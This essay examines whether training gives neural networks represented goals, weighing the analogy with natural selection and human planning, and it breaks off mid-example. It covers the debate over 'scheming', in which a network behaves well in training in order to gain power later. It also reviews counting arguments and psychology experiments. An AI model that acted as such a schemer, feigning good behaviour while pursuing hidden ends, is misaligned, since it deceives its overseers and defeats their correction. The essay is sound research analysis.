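# Human minds and natural selection as evidence that trained networks have goals

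## Goals in minds and networks, and why the question matters

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from training, not from rules written by a programmer. AI safety researchers disagree about whether training can give a network goals in the sense that a person has them. Some cite humans as evidence that it might. Natural selection has no foresight, yet it produced people who work toward goals their distant ancestors never encountered, such as a law degree or a flight to another continent. If selection could produce minds with goals, they argue, training might too. Critics reply that human motivation is too untidy to support the comparison, that selection and training differ too much, or that goals are only a way of describing what people and machines do.

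### Two processes without foresight

Natural selection changes a population when its members differ in inherited ways that affect how many offspring they leave. Variants that lead to more surviving offspring become more common over generations. Mutation supplies new variants whether or not they will be useful. Over a long time this process can build an eye or a brain, but each stage has to work well enough in the conditions of its time, because a trait gains no advantage now from benefits that would appear only a thousand generations later.

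Gradient descent changes a single network. The network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output through a long series of simple calculations, and numbers called weights fix how strongly each part of the calculation affects the next. Training starts from weights that are more or less random. A program runs the network on a batch of examples, measures the error in its outputs, and works out for every weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower that error. It then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. For a weight w, a measured error L and a small step size η, the rule is:

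new w = old w − η × (∂L/∂w)

The fraction is the slope of the error with respect to that weight. The program repeats this step many times with more batches. In reinforcement learning, it gives the network's behavior a score, called the reward, and adjusts the weights to raise that score.

The slope depends on the current network and on results that the program has already measured. Carlsmith (2023) applies this to long-range aims in *Scheming AIs*, a long report on whether AI systems might deceive their trainers. Training that scores results after a month can penalise a network for neglecting that month, but no training can directly penalise it for neglecting the year five trillion, because no measurement from that year ever reaches the weights. Gradient descent also moves in small steps, so even if some very different network would earn more reward, training may not reach it unless a path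 of small improvements leads there.

None of this settles what the finished product can do. Selection had no foresight, and people have some.

### Heuristics and represented goals

A thermostat turns a heater on when the room is colder than its setting and off when the room is warmer. Its mechanism is a single link from a temperature reading to a switch, though it is natural to say that the thermostat is trying to keep the room at 20 degrees. If an electrician replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still turn the cooler on when the room is cold, and the room will get colder.

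The digger wasp *Sphex* is the stock example of a longer routine. The wasp drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes in to inspect, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. Whenever an experimenter moves the cricket a few centimetres during the inspection, the wasp drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again, dozens of times in the classic telling. Real wasps vary more, and the naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre found some that dropped the routine after a few rounds. The routine normally gets food to the larvae, but in wasps that repeat it rigidly, no step depends on whether it is still doing so.

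Suppose a person is planning a trip to see a friend in Lisbon. If the railway cancels her train, she looks for a bus. If she hears that the friend has moved to Porto, she buys a ticket to Porto, although she has never made that trip. She changes a whole set of actions in response to one new fact, and the new actions still lead to her friend.

The traveller has a represented goal, which is an internal state that stands for an outcome and helps cause the choice of actions expected to bring it about. A heuristic is a rule that links a situation to an action without any prediction of the action's outcome. The thermostat follows one heuristic, and the wasp in the story follows a chain of them. People also use heuristics constantly, such as when they brake at a red light.

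This usage is close to the standard one in cognitive science and computer science. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes goals as representations that control behaviour and combine with other goals and with knowledge of the world. Someone who means to run the Boston marathon will train, eat well and turn up at the start. If she also wants to avoid injury and then learns that stretching helps, she will start to stretch. Goals differ from desires, which may never affect behaviour, and from habits, which may persist when they no longer make sense. To tell a goal from a habit, psychologists train a rat to find water in a maze, move the water, and watch whether the rat still heads for the old spot. A rat that soon stops going there gives evidence of a represented goal, while one that keeps going is showing a habit.

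Abel and Ho also use an example to show why combining goals differs from combining behaviours. One rat has learned a route to a large cheese and a small blue one, and another has learned a route to the large cheese and a small pink one. An average of the two routes may run straight to the large cheese and miss both small ones. A rat that combines the goals before planning a route collects all three. Abel and Ho do not offer these properties as a strict definition, and borderline cases are easy to imagine.

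### How the dispute over scheming raised the question

The dispute over goals in networks intensified in a debate about scheming. A network schemes if it behaves well in training in order to gain power later for its own ends. Carlsmith estimated a probability of about 25 per cent that ordinary training methods would produce a schemer, given a network that was goal-directed, aware of its situation and somewhat better than human level. Much of that estimate rests on what he and others call a counting argument. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), one of several posts that continue the dispute, gives the general form: if something comes from a space with many more Xs than Ys, one should expect an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y.

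In Carlsmith's version, the trainers reward a network for collecting gold coins during an episode, a bounded stretch of activity that they score. A network that collects the coins because it values them must have that goal or one that leads to nearly the same behaviour, and a network that values the reward must have that particular goal. A schemer could want almost anything, such as paperclips, staples or happiness over the whole of the future. Any of these goals would give it a reason to collect coins now, keep its trainers satisfied and wait. Far more goals therefore lead to good performance through scheming than in any other way, and the argument's conclusion is that training will probably produce a network with one of them.

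Carlsmith hesitates over this strict form of the argument because it treats every goal as equally easy for training to reach. Most arrangements of car parts are not a car, he notes, but factories still build cars. He relies on a looser form, which he calls unprincipled and informal. It holds that because there are so many routes to scheming, the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone explains why training would avoid it.

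Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, attacked both forms of the counting argument with a parody. They consider a network that learns to add pairs of four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so 19,999 to the power of 99,999,008 different functions fit the examples perfectly, and almost all of them give wrong answers nearly everywhere else. If counting were a reliable guide, the network would memorise its examples and fail on new ones, but such networks do learn to add new pairs. Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that one should give equal probability to each possibility when one has no reason to favour any. They put the probability that scheming would arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

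A defender of counting might accept the principle in a restricted form, which makes goals relevant. The philosopher Michael Huemer proposed the restriction in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* (2009), which starts from a known puzzle. Sue has driven 100 miles in somewhere between one and two hours. How likely is it that she took less than an hour and a half? If every duration is equally likely, the answer is one half. But her average speed was between 50 and 100 miles per hour, and it was above 66.7 if she took less than an hour and a half. If every speed is equally likely, the answer is two thirds.

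Huemer's remedy is to spread the probability evenly over the possibilities at the most explanatorily basic level. Sue's speed causes the length of her trip, so the right answer is two thirds. In another of his cases, someone draws a marble from a bag that holds only red, blue or green ones, then turns a lamp on if the marble is red and off otherwise. The marble's color explains whether the lamp is on, so the three colors should be treated as equally likely. The chance that the lamp is on is therefore one third, not the one half we would get by treating "on" and "off" as equally likely.

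Suppose a network's goal explains its behaviour, as the marble explains the lamp. Then Huemer's restriction rules out the parody, which counts behaviours, but seems to permit the argument for scheming, which counts goals. This supposition would hold if goals were "explanatorily fundamental", a view Belrose and Pope call goal realism. They contrast it with goal reductionism, the view that behaviour comes first and talk of goals only classifies patterns in it. According to reductionism, a network learns many heuristics that different contexts trigger, and observers may or may not find it convenient to summarise these as the pursuit of a goal.

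Even a thorough realist, however, should doubt that Huemer's restriction licenses a count of goals. In Huemer's scheme, causes come before effects, and parts and physical states come before whatever depends on them. He imagines an artificial brain in one of four million possible states, of which 100,000 are painful. The chance that it is in pain is 2.5 per cent, not the third we would get by treating pain, pleasure and neutrality as equally likely. Any goal a network has depends on its weights in the same way, so we should spread probability evenly over settings of the weights. Counting those settings can give a very different result from counting goals. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger made a related objection to the parody. He argued that simple functions correspond to more settings of the weights than complicated ones do, so counting done properly need not predict that networks fail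 on new examples. We don't know how many settings would yield schemers, and we can't find out by listing possible goals.

Belrose and Pope rejected Huemer's view, and Carlsmith wrote in reply that he had not yet heard much reason to accept it.

Belrose narrowed the dispute further with two clarifications on 28 February 2024, the day after the essay appeared. Matthew Barnett had objected that one can expect AI systems to pursue goals robustly without any strong form of realism. Belrose answered that the essay was not meant to deny that some AIs will be well described as having goals. When Barnett asked why it had then argued against realism, she explained that the section was a fallback. If the principle of indifference is invalid, the counting argument fails whatever one thinks about goals, and the section was aimed at people who still wanted to keep some version of the principle. So proving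 that networks have real goals would not by itself rescue the counting argument. Belrose also conceded less in her first answer than it may seem. A reductionist can say that a system is "well described" as having a goal, because a description can fit behaviour even when no state inside the system stands for the outcome.

### Two claims under the word "realism"

The word "realism" in this debate covers two claims that need different evidence. The causal claim is that represented goals exist in a system and help cause what it does. The slot claim is that a system's goal sits in a separate part, a goal slot, which governs the rest and could be refilled without changing anything else. Carlsmith wrote that some discussions of scheming assume such a slot, so that if its contents change, the machinery for achieving goals turns smoothly to the new goal. He contrasted this "clean" arrangement with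 a "messy" one in which goals, skills and impulses are tangled together.

Belrose and Pope's best argument is against the slot claim. They quote the researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that fully separating goals from skills is inefficient. A system ready to serve any goal has to keep information that is useless for its present goal and forgo the shortcuts that specialising allows. Training a network to perform well at particular tasks should therefore tend to mix its goals and skills. That is a good reason to doubt that slots are the default, but a network could mix the two thoroughly and still contain states that represent outcomes and steer its choices.

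Another of their examples does bear on how much a represented objective explains. They imagine a hospital system that prompts a language model for several surgical plans, scores each plan for the risk of a malpractice suit, and picks the one with the lowest score. The score is an explicit objective and it affects the choice, yet the system as a whole need not flexibly pursue the goal of avoiding lawsuits. With enough candidate plans, it might pick one in which the staff clean the operating room forever and never operate, because that plan happens to exploit a flaw in the scorer. So an objective can influence a system's behavior to a greater or lesser degree, and finding one inside the system doesn't establish how much of the behavior it explains.

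More recently, *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) took a position close to reductionism, denying that networks encode goals directly. Its evidence includes an experiment with up to 1,000 small linear networks, each trained on one of two artificial sorting tasks. Further classifiers, trained to identify a network's task from its raw weights, failed. This suggests that a network's goal may be hard to read directly from its weights. The result has little bearing on the causal claim, because these networks only sorted points into classes. They did no planning, and their "goal" was the task that the experimenters had set.

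In ordinary cases too, one of the two claims can be true without the other. A thermostat has something very like a slot, since anyone can turn the dial and the same mechanism will hold a new temperature, but it does not choose among actions based on what they would bring about. The traveller to Lisbon does, and Carlsmith appealed to human plans like hers in his reply to the essay. David Mathers pointed out in the same discussion that it is a further question whether such a state must also have one exact content, so that a frog's brain represents flies and not just small dark dots.

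The argument that a network might scheme depends on the causal claim. As Carlsmith stresses, a schemer behaves well because it has calculated that good behaviour will bring it power, and it must be ready to stop when the calculation changes. Fixed heuristics could not do this, however well they performed in training. The slot claim matters to arguments that assume training could vary a goal freely while leaving the rest of the network unchanged. Evidence for the causal claim need not support the slot claim. When the traveller changes her ticket to Porto, she shows that a represented end is steering her actions. To show a slot, someone would have to replace her ends altogether and find that her skills, habits and attention immediately served the new ones.

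## Stating the argument from human planning

Natural selection did not prepare anyone for railways, yet the traveller to Lisbon could still change her ticket to Porto. People who cite humans as evidence about networks start from cases like hers. They usually put the argument in a sentence or two, but it has four steps:

1. People have represented goals, and these help cause what they do.
2. Natural selection built the brains that form these goals, and selection has no foresight.
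3. Gradient descent has no foresight either, and it resembles selection in whatever respects allowed selection to produce goals.
4. So gradient descent can produce networks with represented goals.

Carlsmith defended premise 1 in his reply to Belrose and Pope. He wrote that he buys a flight to New York because he wants to go there, and that he has a representation of that goal and of how buying the flight achieves it. He thought goal reductionism risked missing this. If networks are goal-directed only in some thinner sense than people who reason about how to reach explicit goals, he argued, scheming becomes a much stranger hypothesis. His evidence is his own account of why he bought the ticket, which psychologists would want to check by experiment. It would support premise 1 just as well if human brains had not evolved.

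Premise 2 leaves out lifetime learning. Selection produced a brain that can learn, but no gene encodes a goal involving New York. The brain acquired that goal within one lifetime, from maps, friends and films. A critic can therefore ask whether training a network resembles selection, lifetime learning or neither.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth accepted the argument's claim about humans but doubted its claim about trained networks. Commenting on Belrose and Pope's essay, he called the overall point of their section against goal realism "probably mostly-true of LLMs, false of humans". LLMs, or large language models, are networks that learn to produce text. He was judging the models of early 2024, and he thought most of the section's arguments were too confused to give much direct evidence about either people or language models. Still, one can accept premises 1 and 2 in full, as he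 did, and think that a particular kind of training has not done what selection did.

### Three conclusions

Wentworth's verdict is compatible with step 4, which says only that gradient descent *can* produce networks with goals. People often use the human case to support more than that. Three conclusions need separating:

- Possibility: a process without foresight can produce represented goals.
- Frequency: such a process usually produces them.
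- Mismatch: the goals it produces differ from its selection criterion.

One real case is enough to show that something is possible. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, an essay on the dangers of AI, points out that human brains do astrophysics and category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, although no selection pressure favoured skill at either. Novelty alone does not prove much, because an old rule such as "eat what tastes sweet" can cover a new behaviour such as eating ice cream. Astronomers are better evidence because they take many steps, such as polishing a mirror for months, that make sense only in light of the result they expect.

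In *Willpower, Human and Machine*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes how this capacity might have developed. For a long time evolution supplied fixed behaviours, such as growing toward light or mating with anything that has a red dot on its back. Later it supplied drives like hunger, and animals worked out how to satisfy them. Alexander gives the example of opening a fridge and eating a slice of Swiss cheese, which no gene codes for. He was hungry and worked out how to get food.

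A commenter on Kaj Sotala's essay *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023) arranged human drives on a similar scale. At one end is blinking, where the drive and the behaviour are the same thing. At the other end are drives such as curiosity, altruism and the fear of death, which prescribe almost no particular action. For most of history nobody could do anything toward eradicating a disease. Then people learned how diseases work, mass-produced vaccines, coordinated through new international bodies and eradicated smallpox. The commenter argues that people reasoned from old drives to new actions once those actions became possible, though an observer might think humans had suddenly acquired a new drive to eradicate diseases. This is good evidence that selection can produce minds that reason from general drives to new actions, because it could not have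 favoured those particular actions in advance.

The human case is much weaker evidence about frequency, since it is only one case. Showing a mismatch requires a different kind of evidence, a comparison between what people pursue and what would spread their genes.

None of the three conclusions implies a goal slot, though Wentworth did appeal to biology on that question. Belrose and Pope had argued that training a whole network for its task works better than assembling it from reusable parts. Wentworth answered that evolution also shaped organisms as wholes, yet they ended up very modular. Belrose replied that she had looked into modularity and found the concept too vague to be useful. Even setting her objection aside, having separate organs such as a heart and kidneys doesn't imply having a separate compartment for goals in the brain.

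### Plants, computers and a footnote

Many later versions of the argument descend from a short passage by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They define an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Whether a system is an optimiser therefore depends on its internal workings. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because the person who designed it did the searching. If training produces a network that runs such a search, Hubinger and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimiser and the training process the base optimiser. A system could have a represented goal without meeting their definition, because an expected outcome could steer it without it comparing many options.

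They use evolution to illustrate the difference between the two optimisers. To a first approximation, they write, evolution selects organisms for inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly an organism's success in passing on its genes through its own offspring and the relatives it helps. Most organisms, such as plants, are not trying to achieve anything and only carry out heuristics that selection has favoured. Humans also follow heuristics, but their behaviour partly results from goal-directed optimisation in their brains, which is why they can do things that are completely new from the standpoint of evolution, such as build computers. Humans also tend not to care how common their gene variants are in the population, so when they pursue their own objectives they may do very badly by evolution's. Deciding not to have children is "a possible example".

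The passage's two facts about humans support different conclusions. Computers support the claim about possibility, and the decision not to have children supports the claim about mismatch. Neither supports the claim about frequency, and the plants count against it, since selection shaped them too but produced heuristics.

Hubinger and colleagues write in a footnote that they do not expect the comparison to survive intense scrutiny, and they offer it as "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)". This qualification is reasonable because, if premise 1 is true, humans prove that natural selection can produce goals, but they prove the same for gradient descent only to the extent that the two processes are alike. When Hubinger and colleagues discuss the conditions under which training produces mesa-optimisers, they look at features of tasks and training methods instead, and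 they call those conditions "very poorly understood".

### Yudkowsky's argument from 2007 to 2025

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, has argued from evolution for nearly two decades, but the conclusion he draws from it has changed. His essay *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007) takes its title from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who held that an organism carries out the adaptations it has inherited and does not try to maximise its fitness. The same taste buds that led people to scarce and vital sugar and fat fifty thousand years ago now lead them to ice cream, which has more sugar, fat and salt than anything their ancestors could find. A person who deliberately aimed to spread their genes would eat a cookie only if they were starving.

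LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* gives Tooby and Cosmides' reason, which is that selection cannot adjust an individual's behaviour to fit a particular situation. If taste buds were fitness maximisers, someone on a diet with too many calories and too few vitamins would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting.

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay is about purposes that do not exist inside the thing itself, and in particular the difference between what a taste bud does and why it exists. He compares taste buds to a toaster, which will not reshape itself to fit a whole loaf, and to a screwdriver, whose purpose is in the designer's mind and not in its atoms. He mentions planning once, when he traces a chain of causes from the desire for chocolate to the plan to eat more of it and then to getting fat, but he takes it for granted that people plan.

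By 2022 Yudkowsky was using the same material to support a forecast about AI. In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster published through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he writes that humans "don't explicitly pursue inclusive genetic fitness", even though selection optimised for it hard and exactly. He concludes that training on an exact loss function does not put a representation of that function into the network as its goal. He adds that humans stayed roughly in line with reproductive fitness even after farming began, about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise in their abilities. Then a burst of technology, including contraception, came too fast for selection to respond. In his account, the abilities our ancestors evolved generalised as far as landing on the Moon, but their attachment to fitness did not.

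Yudkowsky expected readers to object that gradient descent differs from selection, for instance because it passes more information to the thing it shapes. He answered that such readers give great weight to cases in which no outer process produced a general intelligence, and little weight to "our one data point" in which one did. He also said he saw deep theoretical reasons to expect the same result again, so his argument does not rest on the human case alone. But if we use that case to estimate how often selection produces planning, the estimate depends on which lineages we count. Elaborate planning is rare among all the lineages that selection has shaped, but present in the one lineage that became generally intelligent. The second count rests on a single case, and we would hardly call a species generally intelligent if its members could not plan, so choosing that category largely determines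 the answer.

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a colleague at MIRI, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its third chapter is about whether AI systems will want things. The online supplement to that chapter, *Learning to Want*, claims that building AIs which can do sufficiently impressive things "will tend to cause the AIs to want things". Yudkowsky and Soares define wanting by behaviour, so an AI wants something in their sense if it reliably steers the world toward certain outcomes, anticipates obstacles and adapts when circumstances change. They leave open whether it also has human-like desires or feelings.

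This definition makes the claim easier to defend. Even a goal reductionist could accept the claim, since Belrose did not deny that some AIs will be well described as having goals. The book's use of "wanting" therefore neither supports goal realism nor depends on it. A system that anticipates obstacles so reliably may well have to represent the outcome it is heading for, but that needs a separate argument.

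Chapter 4, *You Don't Get What You Train For*, discusses mismatch. According to its supplement, the chapter covers how gradient descent differs from natural selection and what this implies about what AIs want.

### What contraception and sweet food cannot prove

Contraception and sweet food do not prove that humans have inner goals of their own, though discussions of networks often cite them as proof. Natural selection favored having offspring, and people now use condoms and eat doughnuts, but it does not follow that they must be pursuing something else.

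An animal could have no represented goals and follow two rules: eat more of whatever tastes sweet, and mate when aroused. In a forest with scarce fruit and fertile partners, these rules keep it fed and lead it to produce young. In a sweetshop with infertile partners, it will grow fat and leave no descendants, without ever having pursued an outcome. A thermostat wired to a cooler fails in the same way when it chills a cold room. But a creature that wants sweetness and plans how to get it would also overeat in the sweetshop, so we cannot tell from overeating which kind of creature we are looking at.

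The toaster and the screwdriver fit well into Yudkowsky's 2007 essay because things with no goals can outlast the conditions that made them useful.

An exchange about sperm banks under Sotala's essay shows how easily the two questions are confused. A commenter pointed out that some sperm donors have hundreds of children and are unusual only in their urge to have them. Nearly any man reading the comment could do the same with less effort than he has put into some video games, and he knows this but doesn't donate. The commenter took this as an excellent example of minds pursuing rewards other than the one that selection favours. Sotala replied that the ancestral environment had no sperm banks, so selection never favoured visiting them, and explaining why men don't visit them doesn't require an inner optimiser. He is right about that, since frogs don't visit sperm banks either. The evidence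 of goals in the commenter's example is that the reader understands what a donation would do and can weigh it against his other plans, not that he has few children.

Contraception is a similar case. A woman who takes a pill every morning to avoid a pregnancy months away is plainly acting with an outcome in mind, and so is a woman who keeps a calendar and sees a specialist because she wants to conceive. Both are evidence that people plan, so the fact that contraception works against fitness adds nothing to the case for represented goals. If we already accept that people have such goals, that fact helps show that the goals differ from the selection criterion.

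### The dispute over fitness

Whether human goals departed from the selection criterion is contested. Soares argued in an earlier essay that they did. In his account, apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. When their descendants became able to reason about genetic fitness, they invented condoms rather than starting to eat and mate for the sake of fitness.

Soares's *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022) separates two claims that his critics had treated as one. The modest claim is that humans do not literally optimise for inclusive genetic fitness and regularly trade it off against other things. The stronger claim is that if an AI valued goodness in the way that we value fitness, the future would not be particularly good. To test the modest claim, Soares imagines an offer to kill you now and replace you with an entity that uses your atoms to spread your genes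 as effectively as possible. A true fitness maximiser would think this practically the best offer anyone could make. Some object that people love their children, but Soares answers that people would still love them if the children gave up their genomes for silicon. A commenter added that in the late 1980s evolutionary psychologists had rejected the idea that animals make decisions by maximising fitness. Earlier biologists had often modelled animals as fitness maximisers, but mostly as a convenient simplification.

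Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, argued that evolution succeeded in aligning humans, contrary to the usual account. He proposed measuring success by the number of copies of human genes. If a typical great ape species scores 1, humans score more than 10,000. He also argued that if intelligent brains tended to diverge from what selection favors, we might expect to find the ruins of intelligent species that stopped reproducing and died out, but we find none. Many individuals leave no children, but he did not count this against his view, because selection works through many trials, most of which fail. He added that some people do seem to pursue descendants deliberately, such as the old nobility, who talked of bloodlines.

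TekhneMakre, Cannell's opponent in much of the discussion, replied that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whether or not the total number of genes is large. Suppose that carriers of gene A have slightly more young than other members of the species, but each copy of A slightly reduces everyone's births. Carriers of gene B have slightly fewer young, but each copy of B slightly increases everyone's births. If the habitat can support only a fixed number of animals, A will spread through the whole species even if the species dies out as a result, and B will vanish. Cannell objected that by this measure a gene could cut a population from a million to ten and still get a perfect score, provided all ten carried it. He added that selection also acts between groups and species. TekhneMakre agreed, but held that selection among genes within a species shaped humans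 almost entirely.

TekhneMakre's argument is stronger, and Cannell's measure has a more basic problem as evidence about goals, because it measures how well a species has done. Another commenter suggested total body mass as a measure of evolutionary success and noted that only cattle beat humans on it, because humans breed them. That doesn't show that cattle have the goal of increasing their total mass. Similarly, billions of people might exist because humans wanted food, safety and company and became good at getting them. Cannell's numbers do show that the mismatch has not so far been disastrous for the spread of human genes, and a doomsayer who cites human evolution as a case of total failure should concede that.

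The two continued their exchange in a published dialogue, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), where TekhneMakre changed position. Evolution does not plan or care about the distant future, so it makes little sense to say that it has a utility function, a ranking of outcomes that humans could be out of line with. TekhneMakre therefore gave up the phrase "misaligned with evolution" and coined "selection-misalignment" for cases where a process selects strongly for X and produces an agent that pursues Y. This definition does not require evolution to want anything. Cannell still held that only the effect on fitness mattered, and that predictions of a future collapse could not count as evidence.

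Sotala raised a different objection, arguing that selection never selected for fitness. He imagines a breeder who likes pale moths and starts with 100 of them, in which 60 per cent of the gene copies are the variant for paleness and 40 per cent are the variant for darkness. The breeder lets all the pale moths breed, along with three quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones, and each breeding moth contributes 100 copies to the next generation. The paleness variant goes from 120 copies to 5,400, a fitness of 45, while the darkness variant goes from 80 to 2,600, a fitness of 32.5. In his view the breeder was selecting for pale moths, and the two fitness numbers only measure how strongly. Sotala argues that "fitness" in nature is likewise a single name for selection that favoured different traits at different times, such as pale moths in clean woods, then dark ones when soot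 blackened the trees, then pale ones again.

Some theoretical work supports this view. *Concepts of fitness and selection* compares four major definitions of fitness and concludes that fitness can measure the intensity of selection under all of them, and that the basic theory of evolution does not need the term. But biology does not require this choice. Jeler, in *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection*, reports that philosophers have used both kinds of definition side by side for decades.

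Sotala also disputed the usual history, in which the sex drive produced children until contraception broke the link. Foragers limited their families long before the pill by killing some of their children. Among the Ache of Paraguay, parents killed about a fifth of their children, and in one study of the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Forager families are generally small because children are a burden on the move, while farming families are large because children can work. So selection seems to have given people several desires, including one for children, and a way of weighing them that depends on circumstances. In a 2022 survey, 22 per cent of people neither had children nor wanted any. If we say that selection favoured caring about offspring, then most people still do what selection favoured.

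Sotala's critics made two good replies. One is that infanticide is a poor substitute for contraception, because the mother has already borne the burdens and dangers of pregnancy. The other is that the breeder's preference for pale wings makes pale moths fitter, whereas in the wild a colour spreads *because* it helps moths survive and reproduce on sooty or clean bark. Survival and reproduction explain why selection favoured pale moths, then dark ones, then pale ones again, so they are a better account of what selection was selecting for than any colour is.

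Neither description is simply wrong, and the size of the mismatch depends on which one we choose. People rarely care about the frequency of their genes, but they often care a lot about food, allies, sex and their children. Zack Davis makes the same point in *The Standard Analogy* (2024), a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist about AI. The optimist remarks that we say farmers breed cows for milk, not for fitness. By that standard, natural selection bred humans to mate, hunt, gather, win allies and avoid disease, and it mostly produced humans who do these things.

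Sotala eventually accepted a weak form of the argument: a drive that once served some purpose will persist in new surroundings whether or not it still serves that purpose, so an AI trained to do X in one context may not do X in another. He rejected a strong form, on which we should expect the AI's behaviour to become unrecognisably different from X. A commenter on Cannell's essay made a similar distinction, arguing that human evolution shows that a system trained on X need not want X, but not how likely such a system is to fail catastrophically at X. The commenter refused to estimate that probability without knowing the learning algorithm.

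Whether the departure is predictable matters a lot to someone training a network. Davis's pessimist cites breeding experiments that went wrong. Selecting insects for small populations produced ones that ate larvae, and selecting the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop produced bullies that made their neighbours lay less. The optimist grants that such results can surprise a breeder who has not thought carefully about which traits the selection favours. But she thinks aliens watching early humans could have foreseen that their civilised descendants would care about "sex and sugar and fun". The pessimist agrees that sane aliens could, and adds that they would also foresee today's language models coming to care about things other than being helpful and honest.

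## Checking whether people act on represented goals

Carlsmith's evidence that people have represented goals was his own account of why he bought a plane ticket. Psychologists can check such claims without anyone's account, so their method works on rats as well as people. They examine what can change a behaviour. Only new successes and failures can weaken a heuristic that grew out of past success. But if someone chooses an action for its expected outcome, the choice should change when they learn something new about the outcome or how to reach it, before they try the action again.

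Both kinds of control produce the same behaviour while conditions stay the same. To tell them apart, an experimenter teaches an action, changes one fact, and observes the learner's behaviour before the learner sees any new results.

### Making an outcome worthless

In outcome devaluation, the experimenter changes how much the outcome is worth. The method has three steps:

1. Teach an action that produces an outcome, such as a particular food.
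2. Make that outcome worthless, without involving the action.
3. Offer the action again but withhold the outcome, and see whether the action becomes less frequent.

Psychologists call the third step, in which pressing delivers no food, a test in extinction. If the food still arrived, even a simple habit-learner could find it disgusting and press less on the next try. Without the food, the animal can't learn during the test that pressing now leads to something it dislikes.

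Adams and Dickinson reported the first such result with an induced food aversion in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981). They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. For one group, they then repeatedly paired eating the pellets with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. A second group also received pellets and injections, but at separate times. The first group came to eat fewer pellets, and it also pressed the lever less than the second group in a later test where pressing no longer delivered pellets. Since pressing had never made them ill, the rats had to remember which food the lever produced and combine that with what they had since learned about the food.

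Because both groups had been ill, general sickness cannot explain the difference. In later, more selective tests, thirsty rats learned several actions whose outcomes differed only in a minor flavour. The rats became less likely to perform the actions that produced a flavour if illness had followed it, and more likely if experimenters had instead paired it with sugar.

Hunger seems to affect this behaviour indirectly. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, rats learned to press for pellets while hungry and then took the extinction test when they were no longer hungry. They pressed less than hungry rats only if they had already eaten the pellets in that state. Apparently a rat has to learn that pellets are worth less when it is full, which it would not need to do if hunger controlled pressing directly.

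Valentin, Dickinson and O'Doherty (2007), in *Determining the Neural Substrates of Goal-Directed Learning in the Human Brain*, adapted the method for people. Nineteen volunteers in a brain scanner learned to make choices that delivered tomato juice, chocolate milk or orange juice. The researchers then gave each volunteer one of these drinks until they wanted no more, and repeated the choices in extinction. According to the summary by Dolan and Dayan (2013) in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, people cut back on the actions that had led to the drink they were sick of, and largely kept up the others.

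In *Devaluation and sequential decisions* (2014), Friedel, Koch and colleagues repeated the procedure with 18 men who had agreed to fast for at least six hours. On each trial a man chose between two abstract pictures. In a food pair, one picture delivered half a millilitre of chocolate milk or tomato juice half the time and fruit tea a quarter of the time. The other delivered only tea, a quarter of the time. After 150 trials the men ate chocolate pudding or tomato soup until they refused more, eating 357 grams on average. They then made another 150 choices with no chocolate or tomato on offer.

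Friedel and colleagues excluded four men, two who had not learned the task and two who never tired of the food. The other 14 chose the picture linked to the devalued food less often in the first ten test trials than in the last ten training trials, while their choices for the other food did not fall significantly. The statistical evidence was modest (p = 0.04 for the main comparison), but the result agrees with the earlier human study and with decades of animal research.

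None of the men had eaten anything unpleasant after choosing a picture, so it is hard to argue that the picture had simply lost its appeal. The pictures had produced milk or juice, whereas the men had eaten pudding or soup. Something has to connect a bowl of tomato soup to an abstract picture, and the obvious candidate is a memory that the picture leads to something that tastes of tomato.

With people, experimenters can also devalue outcomes other than food. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, which is mainly about five failed attempts to induce habits in volunteers, describes studies that devalued an electric shock by removing the electrodes. In other studies, the experimenters simply told participants that an outcome was no longer desirable, for instance because a currency had lost its value. Telling them this served the same purpose as giving the rats lithium chloride.

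### The two-step task

Devaluation can involve just one action and its outcome. In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) used a game with two choices per trial to test whether people use knowledge of an intermediate step. A player first picks one of two Tibetan characters, whose meanings are irrelevant to the task. Each character usually leads to its own pair of options, but in 30 per cent of trials it leads to the other pair. The player then picks one option from the pair and either wins money or does not. The chances of winning drift slowly throughout the game, so players have to keep learning.

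Suppose the first character usually leads to the blue pair and the second to the pink pair. A player thinks the best blue option and the best pink option each pay half the time. She picks the first character, reaches the pink pair against the odds, chooses an option there and wins. Which character should she pick next?

A habit-learner strengthens whatever came before the win. She had picked the first character, so its value might rise from 0.5 to 0.6 while the second stays at 0.5, and she will tend to pick the first again. A planner uses the win to update her estimate of the pink option, say from 0.5 to 0.6, and then works out where each character is likely to lead:

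value of first character = (0.7 × 0.5) + (0.3 × 0.6) = 0.53

value of second character = (0.3 × 0.5) + (0.7 × 0.6) = 0.57

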